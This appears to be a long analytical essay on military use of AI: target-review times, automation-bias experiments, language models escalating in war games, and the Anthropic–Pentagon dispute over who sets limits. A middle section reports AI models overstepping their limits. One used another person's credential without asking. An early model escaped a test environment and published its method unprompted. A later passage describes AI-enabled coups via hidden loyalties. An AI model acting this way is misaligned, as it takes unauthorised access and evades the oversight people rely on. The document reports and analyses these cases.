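The best-known account of very brief human review comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about software called Lavender. The officers said that it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants.

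The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then let staff rely on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check the person was a man, and described his role as little more than a stamp of approval.

The Israeli military denied this, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal requirements. Both sides agree that a database existed and that people approved targets, but they disagree about how carefully those people checked. The officers had direct experience but may have seen only part of the process,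 while the military had an obvious interest in denying their account. Without the military's records, outsiders cannot determine how common the 20-second check was.

### What more time can buy

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. One reviewer would need under six hours to check them all at 20 seconds each, or about 167 hours at ten minutes each. The number of wrong targets that get through depends on how many the reviewer catches.

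| Share of errors caught | Wrong targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Share of the approved list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 0.6% |

The last column assumes the reviewer approves all 900 correct targets. These catch rates are only examples, since no military has published its own.

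Twenty-one people could do 167 hours of review in one eight-hour shift. Spending ten minutes on each of the 13,000 targets from the first month in Iran would have taken about nine reviewers a day. In practice, reviewers would also need training and fresh images, and a missile launcher may drive away while they wait. But a large military can spare ten minutes to check a fixed site such as a building, so if it allows only 20 seconds, it has usually chosen to do so.

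More time helps only if the reviewer has the information to find the mistake. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors come from an old database that the reviewer also uses. If she catches 80% of the other 60, she stops 48 wrong targets and approves 52. Another hour with the same files would do little about the 40, and a second reviewer wouldn't help much unless he had different information. The error at Minab seems to have been of this kind, and a recent satellite image would probably have helped more than several extra approvals.

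Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small". He also pointed out that the software does not address whether hitting more targets faster will win a war. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. Reviewing targets, even correctly, does not give a person any say in whether the campaign makes sense.

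### Experiments on people who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Few published experiments test for it in serving soldiers, so much of the evidence comes from other security staff or from civilians doing military tasks.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested a real security system of the kind Australian passport staff use to look for fraud. The software compares an applicant's photograph with a large database and shows a shortlist of similar faces, and a person decides whether any of them is the applicant. In the first experiment, student volunteers got more than half of the decisions about adults wrong. In the second, trained passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but a group of specialist facial examiners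 did better by 20 percentage points. Careful selection and specialist training may explain the examiners' better results, since practice alone did not make people good reviewers.

In the 2007 study *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested a task closer to Maven's. They asked 18 people to match enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them, with help from software that was sometimes wrong. Correct advice made people faster. When the software was usually right, its occasional mistakes did more damage if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. The sample was small, but the result suggests that better software may not make human review easier, because people who see fewer mistakes may look for them less.

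In a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, civilian volunteers briefly saw images of people marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to say which group one unmarked image belonged to and whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell sharply. They had no military training, and the images were hard to remember, so soldiers with real evidence might have resisted more.

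People's trust in a machine's advice varies with their experience of AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI could therefore make an officer a worse reviewer.

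Similar errors have happened in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The system had classified the British aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew accepted the classification.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that putting a human "in the loop" is too weak a safeguard. It says staff should also be able to reject the model's output without disrupting the work, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. Doubtful or serious cases should go automatically to a more senior reviewer, and the output should never be able to launch an attack directly. The argument is theoretical, but the requirement to show where data came from is relevant to Minab, where a file that displayed the date of its latest image might have prompted someone to order a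 new one.

### Language models in simulated crises

A general may also ask a model what to do next, but then the reviewer has no satellite image to check the answer against. Researchers have tested what models recommend by having them play national leaders in a crisis.

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent and chose an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model ever surrendered or fully gave way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in those with a deadline.

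*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, a 2025 study by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, asked seven models separate questions based on 400 expert-written scenarios about subjects such as military escalation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model tested recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A government that switches to another supplier's model may therefore get different advice about war without realising why. Models also often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the US and Britain.

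These results are easy to exaggerate. The casualties in a game aren't real, and a model may respond as if the goal is to win. No one proposes to let Claude command a nuclear arsenal, either. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter showed that two simple changes to how people used a model greatly reduced escalation in an earlier war game. That is reassuring for a careful user, but if a deadline or a few lines of instruction can change the advice this much, an officer who sees only the final recommendation has little idea how reliable it is.

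### Whether models are too unreliable to fire on their own

Amodei objected to lethal autonomy on the grounds that today's AI systems are not reliable enough for it. Anthropic's tests from around that time give some support to his view, particularly on whether a model stays within its instructions.

In February 2026, the month Amodei made the argument, Anthropic reported in its assessment of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that the model sometimes took risky steps without asking permission. In one case, a user asked the model to label a proposed change to computer code, but the model was not logged in to the website. It searched for a password-like token, found one that belonged to somebody else and used it without asking the user to log in.

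Anthropic reported another case in April, in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. A researcher had told an early version to try to escape from a secure test environment and send him a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

A commander might tell a drone to destroy a missile launcher inside a valley. If the launcher drives into the next town, a system that treats the valley's boundary as an obstacle to its task might follow it there. Even rare failures like this can matter. If a system exceeded its instructions once in 1,000 missions and the military flew 1,000 missions a day, that would happen about once a day.

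However, both cases involved models working on computers, with many tools and few physical limits. Engineers can build a drone that cannot fire outside a set area, whatever the model recommends. Claude Gov also has different training, and newer models may follow instructions better. The evidence supports Amodei's caution about giving a general-purpose model freedom to act, but it does not measure how often Claude would pick the wrong target.

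Older accuracy figures have a similar limit. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. The Maven figure is for image recognition software, which may have improved a great deal since then and is a different technology from a language model.

Supporters of autonomy answer that soldiers are unreliable too. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has long argued that a machine could follow the laws of war better than a person because it does not get frightened or angry, or fire early to save itself. It also doesn't get tired. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported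 that it was descending towards them.

This argument has merit, especially for narrow tasks. Engineers can test a missile-defense system against thousands of realistic attacks and compare its results with a crew's, but they cannot test a general-purpose model against everything it might encounter in a city. The model's mistakes may also be harder to contain. Tired soldiers make different mistakes in different places, while a fault in one model can recur in every weapon that uses it. A model that performs better than soldiers on average could therefore still cause a worse disaster before anyone noticed.

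A fair test would put the model and ordinary soldiers in the same conditions and count the civilians each hit and the real threats each missed. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon publicly offered such a comparison during the dispute. Without one, Amodei's position is reasonable for weapons that attack people, since a wrong strike cannot be undone. It is less convincing for a laser that shoots down drones, which is probably why Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for defence.

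AI could also check people's work. Software that compared every proposed target with analysts' notes and recent satellite images might have caught the mistake at Minab, and The Decoder notes that AI is supposed to close such gaps. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features like this, "so they don't get them". He thought checking the result afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

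Amodei's argument about reliability also applies to some uses Anthropic allows. If Claude is too unreliable to choose a target by itself, its rankings and summaries will sometimes be wrong too, and the company is relying on the Pentagon's reviewers to catch the errors. Anthropic's red line required a person to be involved but, as far as the public record shows, did not require that person to have ten minutes for the review, a recent photograph or a way to see where the information came from.

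## Who ought to set the limits

The courts decided what the Pentagon could lawfully do to Anthropic, but not who should set the limits on a military's use of AI. The candidates proposed so far include elected officials, the developer, the legislature, some body outside the executive, and even the model itself. Each has a decent argument behind it, but most of the arguments are too weak to establish all that their supporters want.

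### Officials who answer to voters

Hegseth's case is that decisions about war affect everyone's safety, so the people who make them should answer to the public. The president faces elections, and the defense secretary answers to the president. Nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei, and voters can't remove him. If his company's terms rule out a lawful use, someone the public doesn't control makes part of a decision about war. Trump wrote more bluntly that "WE will decide the fate of our Country" in a post that Common Dreams quoted.

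The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) added that it is unfair for a company to sell into the defence market, present itself as indispensable, and then "claim the right to decide" when the country may use its product (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). In August, AFPI accepted that a company may "decline its business" and objected only to a supplier keeping a veto after the military has come to depend on it.

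That narrower version is more persuasive, since a surgeon may turn a patient away but may not walk out halfway through the operation. The argument fits the 2026 dispute badly, though, because Anthropic's limits were in its terms from the start and the Pentagon asked to change them. A customer that builds a product into its systems under known terms also has a weak claim to better terms later.

The premise about accountability also has a gap, because it supports elected government as a whole and not the defense secretary in particular. Representative Whitesides (2026) wrote to Hegseth on the day of his deadline that the ultimatum risked "sidestepping Congress's oversight". *In Claude We Trust?*, by AFPI's own Joel Thayer (2026), calls setting the terms of war a job for the federal government, "including Congress". Officials can also use a classified system in ways that voters never hear about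 and so can't punish.

A defender of Hegseth can answer that congressional committees may ask about secret programmes, and that weak control by voters is better than none. This is a good answer to a company that wants to choose how the military fights, but a poor one to a company that only declines to take part. A doctor who refuses to attend executions does not decide whether the state has a death penalty, as long as the state can find another doctor.

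### The company that built the model

Two different arguments support the developer, and they justify different limits.

The argument from expertise is that a developer knows better than its customers how its model fails, and that nobody should supply a product for a use in which they expect it to fail dangerously. Amodei made this argument about autonomous weapons, writing that Anthropic would not "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

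This argument can't support the red line on mass surveillance. Amodei opposed mass surveillance because Claude would be good at it, and a developer has no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should have. Even on weapons, the developer knows only part of what matters. Its engineers may know how often a model misidentifies a vehicle, but a commander knows what will happen to the troops if nothing stops the vehicle. The Pentagon could hear Anthropic's warning, run its own tests and reasonably decide to take the risk. The developer's expertise is therefore a strong reason to consult it, but a weaker reason to let it make the final decision.

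Thayer also attacked Amodei's standing to give such warnings. If Amodei believes AI might destroy humanity and builds it anyway, Thayer asked, "what moral high ground does he claim to be standing on?" The question is fair, but it doesn't show that Amodei was wrong about Claude. He was saying his own product wasn't good enough for a lucrative use, and sellers who say that are usually worth believing.

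The developer's case for a right to refuse rests on freedom of contract. On this argument, nobody has to sell, so a seller may attach conditions, and a buyer who dislikes them may go elsewhere. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that restrictions on use, such as limits on use in certain countries or by children, are very common in technology. Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) quotes a brief for Anthropic in which a group of former national security officials wrote that the company may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses, just as the Pentagon may refuse to buy them.

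TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) adds that Congress chose to let sellers' terms into government contracts. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, to save the time and money they would spend developing and testing their own. Those purchases normally come on commercial terms, with clauses added only where the law requires them or where they match ordinary business practice. The trade associations warn that if an agency can respond to a dispute over such terms with a security designation, technology firms will "rationally recalculate" whether to sell to the government. The rule is only a preference, so the Pentagon may still bargain for different terms. But because Congress chose to buy this way, it is hard to call a supplier's ordinary terms an intrusion on the state.

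Freedom of contract protects foolish limits as well as wise ones. By the same argument, another developer could forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan or patrol the Mexican border. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other large AI company, but thinks the use of AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He also doubts that voluntary principles last. Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI in 2024, and in January 2026 the company announced personalised ads.

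Defenders of a seller's right to refuse reply that the right only has to leave the buyer free to find another seller, even if it doesn't produce good rules. The Pentagon found another seller within hours. On this view, Anthropic was deciding what its own staff and product would be part of, as a printer does when turning down a pamphlet, rather than setting the country's policy on surveillance.

### The legislature

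Both of those positions leave the rules with people who can rewrite them without a public debate. The argument for Congress is that rules about watching citizens and killing people should be general, public, hard to change, and made by representatives of everyone affected. A statute would also bind every supplier and every agency, whereas Anthropic's red lines stopped applying to the Pentagon's work as soon as the Pentagon moved to other models.

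People who otherwise disagree about the dispute agree that legislatures should have a role in setting the limits. Thayer wrote that a worry about legal surveillance is "better had in Congress" than in a contract negotiation. Abiri calls the use of AI in targeting a question for "legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics". Brianna Rosen of Oxford University objected that OpenAI's safeguards came out of hurried talks "behind closed doors, and without congressional oversight".

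Amodei wants legislation too, but doubts that it will come in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay from 2026, he writes that Congress can take several years to act, while in four years AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. He also warns about rigid rules. When his company, Anthropic, wrote fixed safety requirements for its future models, he says, it risked putting 95% of its effort into requirements that turned out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest dangers. Such mistakes are much harder to fix in a statute than in a company's own framework, which the company can change fairly easily.

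Congress can keep some of its laws from going out of date by regulating procedures rather than technology. A rule that the government needs a judge's approval to analyse a citizen's movements would still work when a better model arrived. The slowness of Congress is a harder problem, because some rule has to apply until it decides. Thayer would say that existing law applies in the meantime, so the military may do whatever Congress has not forbidden.

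Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives an example that counts against this. He writes that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in public places. Lawmakers had little reason to forbid this, because nobody could have listened to all the recordings. A model could now transcribe them and infer how loyal each citizen is. Congress's silence about a practice that was impossible until recently is poor evidence that it approves.

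Congress's silence doesn't give Anthropic any authority either, but it does give the company a respectable reason to hold back for a while. A contract could therefore make a limit lapse once Congress legislates on the subject. If Congress debated the bulk analysis of Americans' records and allowed it with safeguards, Amodei could no longer say that the law had not caught up. He could still think the practice wrong and decline to sell, but he would then be disagreeing with the country's representatives, which would leave him more open to criticism.

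### A check outside the executive

A statute has effect only if people obey it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders, and the chance that enough of them will refuse has limited what a ruler can safely attempt. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow with a plan that depended on special forces storming the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. The commanders of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within days.

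Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, so a leader who controlled it would need far fewer people willing to carry out orders. They describe three ways this could become dangerous. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone who builds the systems could give them a secret loyalty that testers don't find, and the systems could pass it on when they help build their successors. Or a small group could have sole access to AI with superior abilities in areas such as military planning or hacking.

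Amodei similarly fears that a handful of people might run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, a danger he calls having too few "fingers on the button." He suggests that courts or a legal review panel could hold an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons, and that the US should ban their use within the country. He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

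In a war, an enemy who got hold of the off switch could disarm the country, and a panel of lawyers can't rule on a missile attack in 90 seconds. A supporter of Hegseth could add that the panel would be unelected, just as technology executives are. These objections are strong against a panel that supervises operations abroad, but much weaker against one that controls only the use of armed machines inside the country, where decisions seldom have to be made in seconds and where the danger of a coup lies.

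US courts can already order an abusive president to stop, but they have no troops. They depend on officials to pass the order on and on armed people to comply. If machines replace those people, the machines must be built to stop when a court orders it. Requiring this would add little new authority, because it would mainly keep the courts' existing authority effective.

The whole argument rests on a forecast, since no government today has an army that could hold a country without human soldiers. It also only partly supports Anthropic. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers ban help with coups in their terms for government contracts, a usage limit much like a red line. But they worry about the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state, and so does Amodei. He fears China's Communist Party most, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large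 data centres, and then AI companies. Companies lack the legitimacy of a state, he writes, and their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". A developer's refusal is one existing check on the executive, but on this argument developers need to be checked too.

### A model that refuses unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should have duties like those of soldiers, who may not carry out an order to shoot prisoners, and officials, who can't excuse torture by saying a superior ordered it. They warn about "AI henchmen", agents that do whatever their principal wants and have neither a human employee's fear of prison nor a conscience. They propose designing agents that refuse to break important laws even when the user insists, and they think this matters most when the user is a government.

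Anthropic's public constitution already contains a version of this rule. It compares Claude to a soldier who might "refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" and tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate grabs for power, even if Anthropic asks. As Abiri stresses, the constitution does not govern the military models, which may need such a rule most.

Somebody has to decide what is unlawful, and every candidate has a drawback. If the Pentagon's lawyers decide, the model will refuse only what the Pentagon has already ruled out. If the developer decides through training, its reading of the law becomes a limit that the public never approved and may never see. A court would have more authority than either but usually can't rule in time. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open how an agent should judge whether an act is illegal.

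A partial answer comes from American military law, which presumes that orders are lawful unless they are patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A model could follow the same standard. It would refuse to plan an attack on peaceful protesters. Where competent lawyers might disagree about whether an order is legal, it would flag the problem and leave the decision to a person. This would keep the developer's opinions about unsettled law out of the Pentagon's work.

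But a model held to that standard would not enforce Anthropic's first red line. The government can probably buy and analyse Americans' records legally, so a law-abiding model would help it do so. The proposal is quite compatible with an any-lawful-use clause, because the clause covers only lawful uses. The Pentagon would therefore find it harder to object to this proposal than to a usage policy, although its request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" suggests that it might still object.

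The practical objection is that a model has only the information people give it. An official who wants help against protesters can describe them as armed insurgents, and an enemy who gets into the system could invent evidence of a war crime to make the model stop working. Soldiers can be deceived too, but they are usually there and can check for themselves. Requiring confirmation from a second, more senior person, instead of having the model simply stop, can reduce the harm from its mistakes and leaves a record of who insisted.

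A deeper disagreement is over who should hold the controls. Wei and Shu, who want militaries to keep control over systems they buy from private suppliers, list "refusal logic" among the things that the state should own. Their design puts the red lines in a layer of software that the government runs and suppliers can't change. This addresses the concern that a developer might hide guardrails in its model, but it also lets the government switch refusals off, which matters because the argument for law-following AI is strongest when the government itself is breaking the law.

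The public could also have a say in what the model refuses. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for a model. The resulting set overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own and put more weight on impartiality. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and performed equally well on tests of language and reasoning. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment. The experiment shows that a developer doesn't have to write these rules alone, though a thousand volunteers don't have the authority of a legislature.

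### Reckless companies, abusive governments and sole suppliers

The arguments so far mostly depend on the assumptions that both sides mean well and that the Pentagon has a choice of models. Without those assumptions, they lead to different conclusions.

If a reckless developer sells a barely tested model for use in weapons, the argument from expertise fails, because it depended on the developer knowing and caring how the model fails. Freedom of contract still allows the company to refuse a sale, but the danger here is that it will agree to one. A reckless company would probably train its model carelessly too, so the model's refusals would be unreliable. The case for letting elected officials set the limits is stronger here, provided they do their own testing, and so is the case for legislation.

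Amodei's later essay proposes such a law, under which outside experts would test the most powerful models and the government could block those that fail. But he would limit that power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that speeds up the other dangers. The list omits mass surveillance and the reliability of weapons, the subjects of his own red lines, so his plan would leave those to contracts and to the separate laws he proposes.

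Much of this reverses if the government is abusive. If an administration has a model search purchased records for people who organise against it, elections are a poor safeguard, because the abuse is secret and is aimed at the people who might win the next one. Congress may not help if the president's party controls it. A developer's refusal matters more here than in any other case, but the government can threaten the company or buy from a less scrupulous rival. Refusals trained into the model would be harder to get around, though they fail if the government can retrain the model or find one without them. An outside check with real power over the machines would do the most good, but a government has to accept it before it turns abusive, which is a reason to create one while nobody expects to need it.

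The argument from freedom of contract is weakest when only one supplier has the capability. Chatham House's point that a dissatisfied buyer can find a better contract no longer applies, and the company can decide what the country is able to do by refusing. In early 2026 the Pentagon was close to this position on its classified networks.

A sole supplier strengthens the case for Congress to set the terms more than the case for Hegseth to set them. The law has long required some monopolies, such as railways and electricity companies, to serve everyone, but a legislature or a regulator sets the conditions, not the largest customer. A sole supplier also makes an outside check more urgent, because a government with the only copy of a very capable model is close to the third danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe. They recommend that militaries buy AI from several providers for that reason.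 Wei and Shu give the same advice because of the opposite worry, that a supplier might change its policy or withdraw, and suggest that a military ask whether its mission could continue if one did.

### What former officials, AI staff and the public think

Several people who might have been expected to side with the Pentagon did not. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven when Google's staff rebelled against it, wrote that he was "sympathetic to Anthropic's position", and more so than he had been to Google's in 2018. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (OPB, 2026) quotes him as calling the red lines "reasonable" and saying that large language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons. The former officials who signed the brief for Anthropic include lawyers from past Republican administrations. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits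 on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that in early March another group of former defence and intelligence officials, from both parties, asked Congress to investigate the designation.

Most of these people objected to the punishment, which doesn't mean they think companies should set limits on the military. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official for AI policy, took neither side. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails* quotes him blaming "a lack of trust" on both sides, with Anthropic doubting that the Pentagon would always use the model properly and the Pentagon doubting that it could use the model whenever it needed to.

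Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court, in their personal capacities, when it asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation, according to its April brief (Anthropic, 2026). They did so even though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Their support doesn't show how AI staff in general viewed the dispute, since those who agreed with the Pentagon had less reason to file anything.

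The public has been polled more carefully. The technology think tank ITIF had Morning Consult ask 1,976 adults about the dispute on February 25, two days before Hegseth's deadline, and published the results as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in March, after the designation. For *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Change Research asked 1,541 registered voters whether they agreed with Anthropic or with Hegseth.

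| Poll | Choice offered | For the company | For the military | Democrats for the company | Republicans for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 25 | Companies may restrict use, or must give the military full access | 53% | 29% | 58% | 43% |
| YouGov, March 6–9 | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use AI as it wants | 44% | 25% | 64% | 24% |
| Change Research, March 8–12 | Anthropic's position, or Hegseth's | 47% | 31% | 78% | 14% |

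More people favoured the company in all three polls. Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14% in Change Research's figures, although the firm described support for the company as holding "across party lines". Republican support for the company was lower in the polls taken after Trump condemned Anthropic, and lowest in the one that named Hegseth. The questions differ too much to measure a change, but many people were probably answering as supporters of a party. Voters from military families favoured Anthropic by 44% to 35%.

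Change Research also asked more generally about any company that objects to a military use of its software. 42% said the company should decide, 23% wanted a compromise and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology. One voter who disagreed with the company compared it to a fork maker who forbids customers to eat with their right hand.

People are more certain about the uses themselves than about who should set the limits. In ITIF's poll, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, and Democrats and Republicans agreed at equal rates. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 57% rejected ever letting AI weapons decide on their own to kill, and 29% accepted it. Such views may soften if other countries develop AI weapons. A 2025 Gallup poll found 48% against developing them and 39% in favour,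 but opinions changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* (2025).

These answers weaken the argument that Hegseth should decide because he is accountable to voters, since more voters would have let Anthropic keep its limits than would not. But they are also weak support for letting the company decide. More than half of the people in ITIF's poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and when it asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, the military and AI companies got 14% each. An independent scientific or ethics board was the most popular choice at 22%, while 25% said they were not sure.
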